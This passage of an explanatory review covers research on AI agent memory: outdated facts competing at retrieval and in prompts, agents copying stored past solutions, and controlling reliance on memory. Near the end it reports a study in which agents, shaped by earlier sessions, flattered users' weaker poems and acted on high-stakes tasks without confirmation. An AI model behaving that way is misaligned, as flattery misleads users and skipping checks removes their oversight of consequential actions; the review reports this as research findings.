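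Another option is to overwrite the old record so that it can't be retrieved instead of the new one. When full names were used, software that matched repeated facts by exact name and overwrote the old version ranked the current fact first for 97.2% of questions. With short names, this fell to 16.9%, because the software didn't match "Ebrard" to the person already on record. Matching spellings less strictly raised the figure to 71.4%. Using the same looser matching to identify the person in the question, and then choosing that person's newest record, raised it to 83.1%.

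Murshed's facts suit a newest-first rule unusually well because each later value is a lasting change. A travel agent's memory also contains temporary exceptions. If Elena takes a shared room for one night, a newest-first rule ranks that night above her standing preference for a private room. Ranking memories by date can therefore raise plasticity while lowering stability, unless the software also records which changes are meant to last.

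Dates don't help either when the system fails to retrieve the necessary record. Ding and Wu added time labels to the sessions retrieved by an ordinary system, and overall accuracy rose only from 68.3% to 68.8%. In some of their histories, one session contains the reason for an update and another contains the new value. For those histories, accuracy about the current value was 8.3% with or without the labels, and 91.7% when they supplied the right sessions.

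### Training a selector on interference

Lexical and dense retrieval fail on different cases, so Ding and colleagues trained a small program to choose a mixture of the two for each question:

score = α × lexical score + (1 − α) × dense score

The program, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), picks α from 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. It uses 18 signals available at the time of the question, such as how far the best memory leads the second, how much the two methods agree and how many near-duplicates the store contains. The signals never include which memory is right. The researchers train the program to predict the α that works best for each training example.

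They trained one version on ordinary cases and another on the same cases plus examples with competing memories, then compared the two on updates surrounded by competing memories. Each table cell gives the result without the extra examples, then with them.

| Collection | Correct answers (%) | Right memory ranked above all rivals (%) | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 38.6 → 68.6 | 11.4 → 25.7 | 0.30 → 0.41 |
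| PERMA | 38.6 → 82.9 | 28.6 → 30.0 | 0.77 → 0.29 |
| LongMemEval | 88.6 → 100 | 7.1 → 7.1 | 0.69 → 0.53 |
| HorizonBench | 51.4 → 92.9 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 0.78 → 0.17 |
| MEME | 31.4 → 92.9 | 24.3 → 60.0 | 0.92 → 0.54 |

The extra examples improved answers on all five collections and did not lower accuracy on questions without added competitors. The 70 cases behind each percentage are variants of about ten scenarios, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

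The selector helped mainly by getting the right memory into the top three. It seldom ranked that memory first, and whenever the right memory was present, so was a competitor. On HorizonBench, the agent answered 92.9% of questions correctly even though the right memory outranked its rivals in only 1.4%, so the answering model had to choose between them.

The comparison probably also overstates the method's benefit. On PERMA, HorizonBench and MEME, the version without the extra examples relied heavily on lexical retrieval, whose performance had collapsed on these same collections when old values accumulated. Much of what the program learned from the extra examples was to rely more on dense retrieval, so a designer might get a good part of the gain by using dense retrieval for every question. In the travel scenarios, however, the program moved slightly towards lexical retrieval and still improved.

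A selector trained with one embedding model did not work well with others. With the Qwen embeddings it was trained on, it ranked the right memory above its rivals 14.4 percentage points more often than a fixed mixture did. With three other embedding models, it did 0.3 to 5.3 points worse than the fixed mixture. Retraining it for each model brought gains of 15.0 points with E5-Mistral, 2.2 with NV-Embed and 0.3 with Linq. The selector's signals include raw similarity scores, and a cosine of 0.7 can mean a close match for one embedding model and a mediocre one for another. Anyone who changes the embedding model would have to retrain the selector, and might gain almost nothing from it.

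### Tracking interference memory by memory

Elena's memories compete because they concern the same choice. *When Memories Collide* studies competition between memories about different subjects, which arises when an agent switches to a different kind of task and memories that used to help begin to interfere. In theories of associative memory, part of a pattern retrieves the whole, and overlapping patterns are easy to confuse. The researchers predicted from these theories that a minority of memories would cause most of the interference, and that making memory representations more distinct would reduce it.

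The Associative Interference-aware Memory (AIM) method requires no training and has three parts. Sparse encoding represents each memory with only a few active features, so that memories from different subjects have less in common. A ledger records how much each memory has interfered. An adaptive gate then controls which memories can influence the agent.

An invented example shows why sparse encoding can help. The vectors (0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.51, mostly because they share the two middle entries. If the software keeps only the two largest entries of each, the vectors become (0.8, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0, 0.8), and the similarity falls to 0.28. This should make it easier to avoid retrieving memories about cookery for a question about tax. It would help much less with Elena's old and new room preferences, which are about the same thing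 and ought to match the same question.

The researchers fed agents a stream of tasks that changed subject. Interference was concentrated in a minority of memories, as they had predicted. Sparse encoding substantially reduced interference between subjects without lowering accuracy. AIM was the most accurate of the systems they tested when memory was heavily loaded.

When the researchers repeated the work with a different model, however, the ledger produced most of the benefit and sparse encoding mattered less. The evidence for tracking individual memories is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular encoding. Tracking individual memories also fits the finding that a few memories cause most of the harm. If ten out of 200 memories cause most of the errors, a gate can hold back those ten and leave the rest alone, whereas a general penalty on old or frequently used memories would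 also affect many harmless ones.

It is hard to tell which memory a ledger should blame for a failure, just as it is hard in other systems to tell which memory should get credit for a success. Some of the ledger's benefit could come from spreading retrieval more evenly across memories rather than from assigning blame correctly.

The follow-up experiments also showed that the amount of irrelevant text a model can tolerate depends on the subject. A memory with a bad record in one kind of task may be harmless in another, so a gate that uses a single overall record for each memory could withhold it from tasks where it would help.

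## When old and new facts compete inside the prompt

An agent that retrieves both the old venue and the current one still has to choose between them. Several experiments skip retrieval and put the whole history into the prompt to measure how well models make this choice.

### A stream of updates

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a list of categories, or keys, whose values kept changing. A shortened and rearranged version of their example runs:

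*tools: plunger; landform: plain; visual art: Pollock; tools: ruler; visual art: Basquiat; landform: valley; tools: hammer; landform: dune; visual art: seascape*

The model then has to give the current value of each key, here hammer, dune and seascape. The main experiment had 46 keys with between 3 and 400 values each, in random order. The task requires no reasoning, since a person could read the list backwards and stop at the first mention of each key.

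Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of values per key, so going from 10 values to 20 lowered it about as much as going from 100 to 200. Wang and Sun finished testing in May 2025, with models ranging from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Medium-sized models started with perfect scores, and all but one had dropped to zero by 400 values. The largest models declined more slowly. When there were few old values, wrong answers were usually values that came just before the current one. With more updates, models returned much older values, and eventually some that had never appeared in the list.

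More updates also make the prompt longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the list fixed and changed only the number of keys in the question. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly everything right when asked about two keys and less than 5% right when asked about all 46. Prompt length alone can't explain that drop, but a question about 46 keys also needs a much longer answer. Guo and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by asking about a single key in prompts of equal length. GPT-4o made seven errors in 50 attempts when the prompt included 64 old values of that key, and none when it didn't.

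A larger context window (the maximum prompt length) did not help either. Wang and Sun found that model size predicted resistance to old values across 30 open models (p = 0.005), but window length did not (p = 0.89). Together, the two explained only 26% of the differences in resistance between models.

Telling the models to ignore old values had little effect. An instruction to forget all previous updates to a key, placed late in the list, changed accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and the wrong answers then clustered among the values just before the instruction. Models could also state correctly that the answer was at the end of the list, but they did no better at finding it. Inserting a fake exchange 120 updates before the end, in which the user asked for the values and received an answer, did help. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it otherwise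 did at 30 to 45. The exchange makes the model treat everything before it as already dealt with, so this method would be a poor choice for an agent that sometimes needs its older records.

### The first value or the last

Chattaraj and Raj (2026) used the same kind of list in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* to compare the two directions of interference. Each model read identical lists and had to give either the last value in each category, which tests proactive interference, or the first, which tests retroactive interference. Thirty-nine models, including GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, completed every level.

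With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% for both the first and last values. With 300, it was 25% for the first and 3% for the last. Chattaraj and Raj summarise each model's results as the area under its accuracy curve, with a maximum of about 188. All 39 models scored higher for first values than for last ones, by 69.5 points on average, so proactive interference was stronger than retroactive interference in every model. The gap varied widely, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 178.4 for first values and 170.3 for last ones, while the reasoning model o1 scored 186.4 and 22.0.

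The o1 score of 22.0 for last values looks suspicious. Another reasoning model, o4-mini, got exactly the same score. If the area is calculated by joining the tested levels with straight lines, a model gets 22.0 by answering every question correctly with three values and none correctly with ten or more. A drop this abrupt may come from missing answers rather than from competition between old and new values. Across all models, 42.5% of the errors on last-value questions contained no value.

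People in comparable word-pair experiments usually show the reverse pattern, with new learning disrupting old memories more than old memories disrupt new learning. Chattaraj and Raj take this finding from earlier research rather than testing people themselves, and they note that it depends on the procedure. Wang and Sun likewise cite earlier work in which people's recall of the latest value levelled off as updates accumulated. Neither comparison involves people following 46 categories through hundreds of changes, so the contrast with models is suggestive at best.

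The two papers disagree about the effect of model size. Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained 49% of the variation in recall of first values, but only 6% for last values. But they had to estimate the sizes of commercial models, and gave GPT-4.1 nano the same 1.76 trillion parameters as the full GPT-4.1. Wang and Sun's analysis, which found that larger models handle old values better, is stronger evidence because it used only open models.

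### Why models choose the old value

A model that answers "Room 12" might have lost the information about Harbour Hall, or it might have kept it but failed to use it. Guo and colleagues tested this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's internal state. They used conversations in which a user changes preferences about meals, music or learning. When the models answered with an old preference, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached only 3% to 6%. The current preference was still present in the models' internal states, although a probe can't show that a model was using it.

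Guo and colleagues then measured attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier part of the prompt contributes to the next word. In Qwen, the share of attention going to old values rather than the current one was 19.4 percentage points higher on wrong answers than on right ones. In Llama, the difference was 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

They explain the effect with a simplified model that has one layer and copies whichever value it attends to. Attention turns scores into shares:

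share of the current value = e^s / (e^s + sum over old values j of e^(s_j))

Here s is the current value's attention score and s_j is the score of old value j. If the current value scores 2 points higher than every old one, it gets 7.4 times the weight of each. Its share of the attention is then 88% against one old value, 48% against eight and 10% against 64. This share has the same form as Raaijmakers and Shiffrin's ratio, so old values too weak to displace a memory from the top k can still jointly reduce the current value's share inside the prompt. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of old values, the share follows an S-shaped curve that is almost straight in the middle, much like Wang and Sun's results. Real models have many layers, though, and can learn to favour the latest value by a wider margin.

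Guo and colleagues tested whether attention causes the errors by raising the attention scores of the current value and lowering those of the old values while the model answered. They also tried putting a plain reminder of the current value at the end of the prompt.

| Model | Unchanged (% correct) | Attention redirected | Reminder added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.4 | 81.4 | 98.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5 | 95.2 | 99.3 |
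| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 88.6 | 65.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1 | 91.9 | 82.8 |

Redirecting attention at random positions worked less well, so the improvement is good evidence that attention affects which value the model outputs. Redirection is less useful as a remedy, because the software first had to identify the current value, and at that point it could leave the old values out of the prompt.

The studies also differ on which old value the model returns. In all seven of its errors, GPT-4o gave one of the two most recent old values out of 64. Chattaraj and Raj found that when there were few updates, errors came mostly from early values. So removing only the original version of a fact, or only the one just before the current version, may not be enough.

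### Newer models

Recent models handle simple overwriting far better than earlier ones. Guo and colleagues gave models conversations in which an identifier, such as a meeting room or storage bin, had 256 old values. GPT-4o was right in 4 of 36 cases when allowed a sentence of reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro was right in 34, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right in all 36. Wang and Sun had found that step-by-step reasoning rarely helped the models of early 2025, so their steep curves apply more to those models than to current ones.

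Models still make errors when the history is harder to follow. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels or software builds among 16 slots, then asked what one slot now held. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and ran out of space before answering another nine. Both models got all 40 right when given only the final contents of the slots, which shows the value of storing the current state so that the agent doesn't have to work it out again for each question. The logs require long chains of calculation as well as a choice between old and new values, so these results don't show that a change of meeting venue would confuse either model.

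### Histories that keep changing

Ordinary agent histories lie between these extremes, with many revisions to many facts. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) built the *MINTEval* benchmark from four kinds of history: simple statements about people and objects, conversations with changing preferences, revisions of Wikipedia articles, and changes to software projects. It has 15,600 questions and an average of 86 updates per history. Some questions are about the latest state, some are about an earlier one, and others require counting, ordering or combining several versions.

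Six of the systems used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to write their answers. The table gives their accuracy on the software histories and overall.

| System | Latest state, software (%) | Earlier state, software (%) | All questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 82.0 | 27.1 | 21.0 |
| Dense retrieval, k = 5 | 81.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| HippoRAG | 81.9 | 30.6 | 32.3 |
| AtomMem | 40.8 | 19.0 | 22.1 |
| Mem-α | 71.7 | 4.8 | 28.0 |
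| MemAgent | 82.3 | 24.0 | 33.4 |

The low score for the full history partly reflects a limit of 65,000 tokens, since the Wikipedia histories average 195,000. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which accepts a million tokens, did best of all when given the full history, scoring over 80% on questions about a single fact. Given retrieved or rewritten memories instead, it did hardly better than Qwen.

Lee and colleagues also checked where four of the systems failed on the Wikipedia questions. The necessary evidence reached the model in 58.3% of cases. The model had the evidence but answered wrongly in 25.2% of all cases, or about 43% of those where the evidence reached it. Missing evidence was the larger problem, affecting 41.7% of all cases, as it was in the travel experiments.

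Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, looked at outdated memories in personal assistants. Their benchmark, Memora, simulates ten users over a week, a month or a quarter, with an average of 1,991 sessions per user in the longest version. Its questions ask the assistant to recall facts, reason from them or make recommendations. An answer loses points for using information that the user has changed or withdrawn:

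score = max(0, share of valid facts included − λ × share of outdated facts included)

The weight λ is the fraction of facts on the marking list that are outdated. If the list has three valid facts and two outdated ones, an answer with all three valid facts and one outdated fact scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

On recall, the memory system A-Mem scored 71.8 out of 100 for a week of history and 40.8 for a quarter. GPT-5.2, reading as much of the raw conversation as would fit, scored 25.3 and 23.4. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-32B scored no higher than 28 at any length. On reasoning over a quarter's history, no model or memory system scored above 11. All six memory systems used the older GPT-4o-mini to write their answers, so a newer model might answer better from the same memories.

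For memory systems, the penalty for outdated facts grew with the length of the history. Summed over the three tasks, it averaged 18 points out of 300 for a week of history and 29.5 for a quarter. For models without a memory system, it shrank from 33 points to 18, because old and new facts alike no longer fitted into the prompt. Uddin and colleagues read 25 of the wrong recommendations and traced 16 to outdated memories. In one example, a user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the assistant suggested a historical biography.

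### Choosing k

A larger k makes the prompt more likely to include the current record, but it also lets in more old versions. The table below multiplies the chance of retrieving the current record by the chance of using it, as Ding and colleagues did. It uses invented retrieval rates and the simplified attention model, and assumes that every other record in the prompt is an outdated version. The weaker model gives the current record 20 times the weight of each old one, and the stronger model gives it 200 times.

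| k | Current record retrieved (%) | Right answer, weaker model (%) | Right answer, stronger model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 65 | 59 | 64 |
| 5 | 80 | 67 | 78 |
| 10 | 90 | 62 | 86 |
| 50 | 98 | 28 | 79 |

The best k is 5 for the weaker model and 10 for the stronger one, so a designer who changes the model should tune k again. Recall at k is a poor guide to the right setting because it never falls as k grows.

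Real results are less dramatic. Lee and colleagues varied k in MINTEval with Qwen3.6 and found that accuracy rose sharply between k = 1 and k = 5, then levelled off. The best k was 5 with one embedding model and around 50 with a better one. Many of the extra records in a real store have nothing to do with the fact in question, so they compete less than they do in the table. Some questions also need the old versions. On the Wikipedia histories, counting and ordering questions benefited most from a larger k, since an agent can't tell from the latest record alone how often a venue has changed.

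### Labelling, replacing and deleting

Software can avoid much of the trade-off by handling old versions before they reach the model. The mildest method is to label them as outdated. Guo and colleagues took conversations that repeated an old preference shortly before the question and reworded the repeat to say that the preference was no longer current. Accuracy rose from 79.7% to 98.5% for GPT-4o and from 12.3% to 62.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the repeat with neutral text gave 95.0% and 62.3%, so the label worked at least as well as removal. These conversations had at most six old values, far fewer than the lists in which Wang and Sun's instructions failed.

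Order matters too, at least for small models. When Guo and colleagues moved a labelled old value from 20 or more messages before the question to within eight messages of it, Qwen's rate of outdated answers rose from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in either position. Putting the newest version last, nearest the question, is an easy precaution.

Dates help most when the question mentions one. Lee and colleagues added dates to both the facts and the questions in their simplest histories, and accuracy then fell much less as questions went further back. Part of that gain may come from matching the date in the question to the date on a record. Ding and Wu's time labels did not allow such matching, and they hardly helped.

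Deleting old versions of a fact removes the competition, but it also leaves the system unable to answer questions about the past. A system that erased every outdated fact would avoid all of Memora's penalties but fail MINTEval's questions about earlier states. Mem-α, which often edits its entries, showed this weakness on the software histories, where it answered 71.7% of questions about the latest state and 4.8% of those about an earlier one. Deletion also makes mistakes permanent. If the move to Harbour Hall turns out to be a misunderstanding, an assistant that has erased Room 12 can't go back to it.

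A safer design keeps the old record in the store, marks it as valid from 3 to 10 March, links it to its replacement, and leaves it out of the prompt unless the question concerns the past. The assistant could then answer "Where is the budget meeting?" without the old location in the prompt, and still say where the meeting was originally planned. This works only if the system recognises that a new record updates an old one, which current systems often fail to do. Lee and colleagues found that 87.6% of AtomMem's memory operations added a new entry and only 3.7% changed an existing one, even though most of the histories consisted of revisions.

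## How retrieved experience makes agents repeat themselves

An agent can store its own past work, such as code it wrote for an earlier request, as well as facts about a user. When a similar request arrives, it can retrieve that work as an example. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that agents imitate such examples closely, and named this tendency experience-following. Imitation saves an agent from solving every problem from scratch, but the agent copies bad solutions as well as good ones.

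Xiong and colleagues studied three agents, which ran mainly on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about electronic health records. AgentDriver plans a car's path for the next three seconds. The CIC-IoT agent reads measurements of network traffic and picks the type of attack from a list. Each agent starts with a store of past tasks and correct answers. For a new task, the software retrieves the most similar old ones (four for health records, three for network intrusion and one for driving) and adds them and their answers to the prompt. Afterwards, it may save the new task with the agent's output.

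### Measuring imitation

To test for experience-following, the researchers compared the similarity between the new and retrieved tasks with the similarity between the new and retrieved answers. Each agent needed its own similarity measures.

| Agent | Similarity of tasks | Similarity of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Health records | Cosine between the embeddings of the questions | Score from a program that detects plagiarised code |
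| Driving | Falls exponentially with the distance between two lists of numbers for the car's state, goal and recent path | exp(−d²), where d is the distance between two paths |
| Intrusion | Based on the average relative difference between traffic measurements | Closeness of the answers' embeddings |

For all three agents, the more similar the retrieved task was to the new one, the more similar the new answer was to the old one. That alone doesn't prove imitation, because similar tasks often need similar code. For example, an agent would write similar code for two questions about drug prescriptions even if it had never seen the first answer.

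Changing the stored answers gives better evidence. When Xiong and colleagues added random noise to the paths in the driving agent's initial store, the agent's performance dropped sharply within 500 tasks, even though the software saved nothing new. The tasks attached to those paths had not changed, so the agent was evidently using the paths themselves.

### How one error spreads

Suppose someone asks the health-records agent how many patients received aspirin in March. The agent's code counts prescriptions instead of patients, and since some patients had several prescriptions, it returns 120 when the right answer is 80. The software saves the question and the code. The next day someone asks how many patients received heparin in March. The aspirin record is the closest match, so the agent changes the drug's name and keeps the rest of the code. The answer is wrong again, and the software saves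 the new question and code too. A question about insulin now retrieves both records, so two of the four examples in the prompt use the same wrong method.

A small model shows how far this can go. Let w be the share of stored answers that are wrong, a the chance of an error after retrieving a wrong answer, and b the chance of an error after retrieving a right one:

error rate = a × w + b × (1 − w)

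If the software saves everything, w drifts towards the error rate, and both settle at b / (1 − a + b). With invented values of a = 0.95 and b = 0.20, both settle at 80%, although the agent errs only 20% of the time when it has good examples. The next table adds a filter that keeps every right answer and some of the wrong ones.

| Wrong answers the filter lets through (%) | Error rate in the long run (%) |
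|---|---|
| 100 | 80 |
| 50 | 37 |
| 20 | 25 |
| 0 | 20 |

In the model, filtering out half of the wrong answers brings most of the benefit. The model assumes that the agent retrieves one record at random each time. Real filters also discard some right answers.

Xiong and colleagues measured how errors spread in the driving agent by running each storage rule twice. In the second run, they replaced the agent's own path in every retrieved record with the path a human driver took, which they treated as correct. The agent did worse with its own paths from the start, and the gap widened over time when the software saved everything or used a language model as the filter. With a strict filter, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own paths than with the human driver's. Ida (2026) suggests in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, slides for a Japanese reading group that tabulate the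 published results, that some of the agent's own paths may have been better examples.

### Choosing what to store

The first version of the study, from 2025, compared four storage rules. The model filter uses a language model to judge whether the answer looks successful, except for health records, where it relies on the agent's own signal that it has finished. The strict filter compares the answer with the correct one.

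| Storage rule | Health records (% correct) | Driving (% successful) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed store, nothing added | 16.89 | 40.53 |
| Add everything | 13.04 | 32.48 |
| Model filter | 31.35 | 37.03 |
| Strict filter | 38.86 | 50.94 |

Agents performed worse when they stored every new experience than when they stored none. Using a model to filter which experiences were stored nearly doubled accuracy on health records, but the driving agent performed worse with this filter than with a fixed memory store.

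The sizes of the stores suggest how many wrong answers the health-records filter let through. The strict filter added 912 right answers to the initial 100 records, which at an accuracy of about 39% implies roughly 2,350 questions. In the run with the model filter, the agent would then have answered about 740 questions correctly, but the filter kept 1,781 answers, so well over half of the answers it kept must have been wrong. The agent still did far better than with no filter, much as the small model predicts.

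The strict filter relies on correct answers, which a deployed agent seldom has, so its results show the upper end of what filtering can do. Xiong and colleagues use it to stand in for a human reviewer. Coding agents can sometimes run tests instead, but an assistant that recommends hotels has no comparable check.

For the published version, the researchers tried better model filters, including one fine-tuned on 300 answers marked right or wrong. Ida gives these success rates:

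| Filter | Health records (%) | Driving (%) | Intrusion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed store, nothing added | 16.75 | 40.11 | 71.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.19 | 36.92 | 74.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 32.21 | 40.01 | 68.80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, fine-tuned | 34.66 | 47.37 | 79.50 |
| Correct answers | 38.50 | 51.00 | 85.40 |

Fine-tuning closed about two thirds of the gap between GPT-4.1-mini and the correct answers for the driving agent, and more than a third for the other two agents. Ida doubts that 300 labelled examples per task are always easy to get, especially where it is hard to say what a right answer is. He also notes that answers tracked the retrieved memories more closely under the model filters, and wonders whether this creates a loop in which answers the model rates highly pass the filter, the agent copies them, and the copies pass too.

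A fourth agent, added in the published version, lets the quality of the filter vary smoothly. It predicts the output of a hidden linear function, so the software can compute the exact error of each prediction. A prediction counts as successful if its error is at most 1. When the filter accepted predictions with errors up to 1.6, the agent succeeded on 63.18% of tasks. Tightening the limit to 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0 raised this to 65.78%, 67.35% and 70.95%. The fixed store scored 67.53%, so adding memories helped only with the tightest filter tested.

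### Choosing what to delete

Xiong and colleagues also tested rules for removing stored records. One rule deletes records that the agent rarely retrieves. The health-records agent deletes any record it has not retrieved in the last 200 tasks, and the other agents delete any record they have retrieved at most once in the last 300.

The other rule is based on the results of the tasks that used a record, which Xiong and colleagues describe as "free quality labels". Once the software has retrieved a record about five times, it deletes the record if the average result is too poor. With the strict filter, the cut-off for health records was an average of 0.7, where a right answer counts as 1. For driving, it was an average path error of 5, twice the limit for a successful path. ReMe's rule for deleting lessons follows this one.

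Each cell of the table gives the success rate with the strict filter in the 2025 version, then the number of records left.

| Agent | No deletion | Rarely retrieved | Poor results | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 38.89%, 1,012 | 39.04%, 302 | 42.65%, 784 | 42.88%, 248 |
| Driving | 50.94%, 1,178 | 50.94%, 467 | 51.81%, 846 | 49.81%, 323 |
| Intrusion | 63.33%, 860 | 61.83%, 148 | 67.67%, 755 | 63.50%, 82 |

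Deleting rarely retrieved records shrank the stores by 60% to 83% and lowered scores by at most 1.5 percentage points. Deleting records with poor results saved less space but improved every score. The 2025 version defines the combined rule as deleting a record only when both conditions hold, which would leave more records than either rule alone. The combined rule left fewer, so the software presumably deleted records that met either condition, which is how Ida describes the rule.

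The records that led to poor results had passed the strict filter, so their answers were right for their original tasks. In the health-records store, they resembled new tasks about as closely as the surviving records did, but their answers were much less similar to the new ones. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay, where tasks look alike but need different solutions. A right answer can also come from a wrong method. If no patient received a rare drug twice, code that counts prescriptions instead of patients still gives the right number of patients. That code will pass even a strict filter and be stored for the agent to copy later.

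Deleting records based on their results requires accurate scoring. When a language model both filtered the answers and scored the results, deleting records with poor results lowered the driving agent's success rate from 37.04% to 34.02% and the intrusion agent's from 60.67% to 53.08%. In the published version, deletion also hurt the agent that predicts a linear function, even with accurate scoring. Its success rate fell from 70.95% to 69.80% when the software deleted records with poor results, and to 67.65% when it deleted rarely retrieved ones.

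To simulate a change in an agent's work, Xiong and colleagues sorted the questions into three clusters and ran the clusters one after another. The success rate stayed close to what it was without the shift. For health records, the combined rule did better than judging by results alone. An average over a stored record's whole history probably responds slowly when the work changes. With a cut-off of 0.7, the rule deletes a record with 20 past successes only after nine failures in a row.

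The researchers also capped the health-records store at its initial size of 100 records. After each task, the software removed rarely retrieved records and then, if the store was still too large, the record with the worst results. The agent outperformed one with a fixed store of the same size, so the improvement came from which records it kept. Deleting records by retrieval count suits a steady stream of similar questions like these, but, like decay, it can remove records that are needed only rarely.

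### Old methods on new tasks

A correct record can still mislead an agent whose work has changed. In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) had agents practise one kind of task and then another while keeping the same memory store. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, the agents first had to put an object somewhere, then put a clean object somewhere. In BabyAI, a grid world, they first went to objects, picked them up or opened doors, then had to find a named object. Each stage had 200 practice tasks.

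The researchers compared raw records of every action and observation with short lessons that a model wrote from those records. They measured success on the second kind of task, with and without prior practice on the first kind. Hard cases are those the agent failed without any memory.

| World and form of memory | Second task only (%) | First task, then second (%) | Change (points) | Change on hard cases (points) |
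|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, raw records | 80.5 | 71.0 | −9.5 | −26.1 |
| Household, lessons | 65.5 | 72.0 | +6.5 | +3.3 |
| Grid world, raw records | 53.5 | 46.0 | −7.5 | −12.7 |
| Grid world, lessons | 46.0 | 55.0 | +9.0 | +9.8 |

Earlier experience hurt the agent when it was kept as raw records and helped when it was kept as lessons. In the household tasks, the old records show the agent taking an object, walking to the right place and putting it down, so an agent that follows them skips washing the object when a task requires it. The harm fell almost entirely on hard tasks. Of the 100 household test tasks, the agent completed about 12 fewer of the 46 hard ones and two or three more of the 54 easy ones. It could do the easy tasks whatever it retrieved, but it needed guidance on the hard ones and got the wrong guidance.

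Raw records still beat lessons, 80.5% to 65.5%, for an agent that did only one kind of household task. Even after the switch, the two forms scored almost the same on household tasks, at 71.0% and 72.0%. Much of the apparent advantage of lessons there comes from their low starting score. Lessons can also be wrong, because a model writes them.

The order of the tasks mattered too. When agents practised the harder task first, raw records and lessons carried over about equally well to the easier one. When the agents then returned to the harder task, they showed some forgetting, even though its records were still in the store. In the grid world, success on the harder task fell by 4.0 points with raw records but rose by 3.5 with lessons. In the household, it fell by 5.5 points with raw records and by 3.5 with lessons.

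Hu and colleagues then varied how the software stored and retrieved the lessons. In the grid world, storing each lesson separately, instead of bundling all the lessons from one task, raised the transfer score (the benefit of earlier practice) from 9 points to 15. But final success was lower with separate lessons (47.0%) than with bundles (55.0%), because separate lessons had given only 32.0% without the earlier practice. Choosing the system with the best transfer score would therefore have meant lower final success in the grid world. In the household, retrieving new lessons during the task gave the highest final success of the three arrangements, 78.0%, despite a slightly negative transfer score (−1.5 points).

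An agent that takes many steps may also follow a bad record at first and then recover, which a final success rate can't show. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) therefore measures separately whether a retrieved memory changes the agent's first exposed decision, how far that change carries into later steps, and whether the agent recovers.

### Setting how much an agent relies on memory

An agent may rely on its history even when the user wants it set aside. For example, a researcher who asks for a fresh view of a project may get the old plan back with minor additions. *Controllable Memory Usage* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this memory anchoring and tests whether users can control it.

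The researchers generated histories of 400 research and tutoring projects and wrote requests that an agent could answer either from the project's past or mostly from scratch. Each prompt included summaries of the user's goals, earlier sessions and the current session. A language model then rated how heavily each answer relied on that memory, from 1 (independent of it) to 5 (closely tied to it). Human judges mostly agreed with the model about which of two answers relied more on memory, especially when its ratings were far apart.

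GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two small Qwen3 models mostly scored 4 or 5, even when the prompt asked for low reliance. Asking for high reliance instead shifted the ratings only slightly, so wording alone gave users little control.

Tian and colleagues next trained the Qwen models to follow requests for more or less reliance. Training examples of low reliance were scarce because the models rarely produced them on request. So the researchers generated several answers, rated the reliance each one showed, and rewrote the user's request to ask for that level. They trained the models on 7,000 such examples, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded matching the requested level and giving good answers.

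The measure of control is the average distance between the requested level and the rated one:

| Model | No special instruction | With the rating criteria in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.57 | 1.40 | 1.13 |

GPT-5 scored 1.40 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.44. If the requests were spread evenly over the five levels, an agent that always answered at level 4 would score 1.4, and one that always answered at level 3 would score 1.2. On this average alone, the trained models hardly beat an agent that ignores the request and always answers at level 3. But a breakdown by requested level shows that the trained model's answers did move towards the level requested. The same kind of rating served as both the training reward and the test, though, so the models may partly have learned which answers the judge rates well.

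A simpler way to reduce reliance on memories is to withhold some of them. A judge preferred the trained 4B model to this method by 58.6% to 41.4%, but the trained 8B model by only 51.7% to 48.2%, so withholding worked about as well as training for the larger model. However, withholding can remove facts that the answer needs, and a person or system has to choose which memories to leave out.

Relying too much on retrieved memories can also change an agent's judgement on unrelated work. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents kept notes or transcripts from harmless sessions and used them in later ones. After sessions with users who wanted emotional support, agents missed more mathematical errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poems 55% of the time, up from 21%. Memories of users who had been hurt by uncritical feedback made agents find faults in sound arguments. After sessions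 in which users asked them to skip confirmation during minor coding chores, agents acted on high-stakes tasks without checking. A filter for wrong answers would not stop these memories, because each one records behaviour that suited the session it came from.

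## When a memory moves into long-term storage

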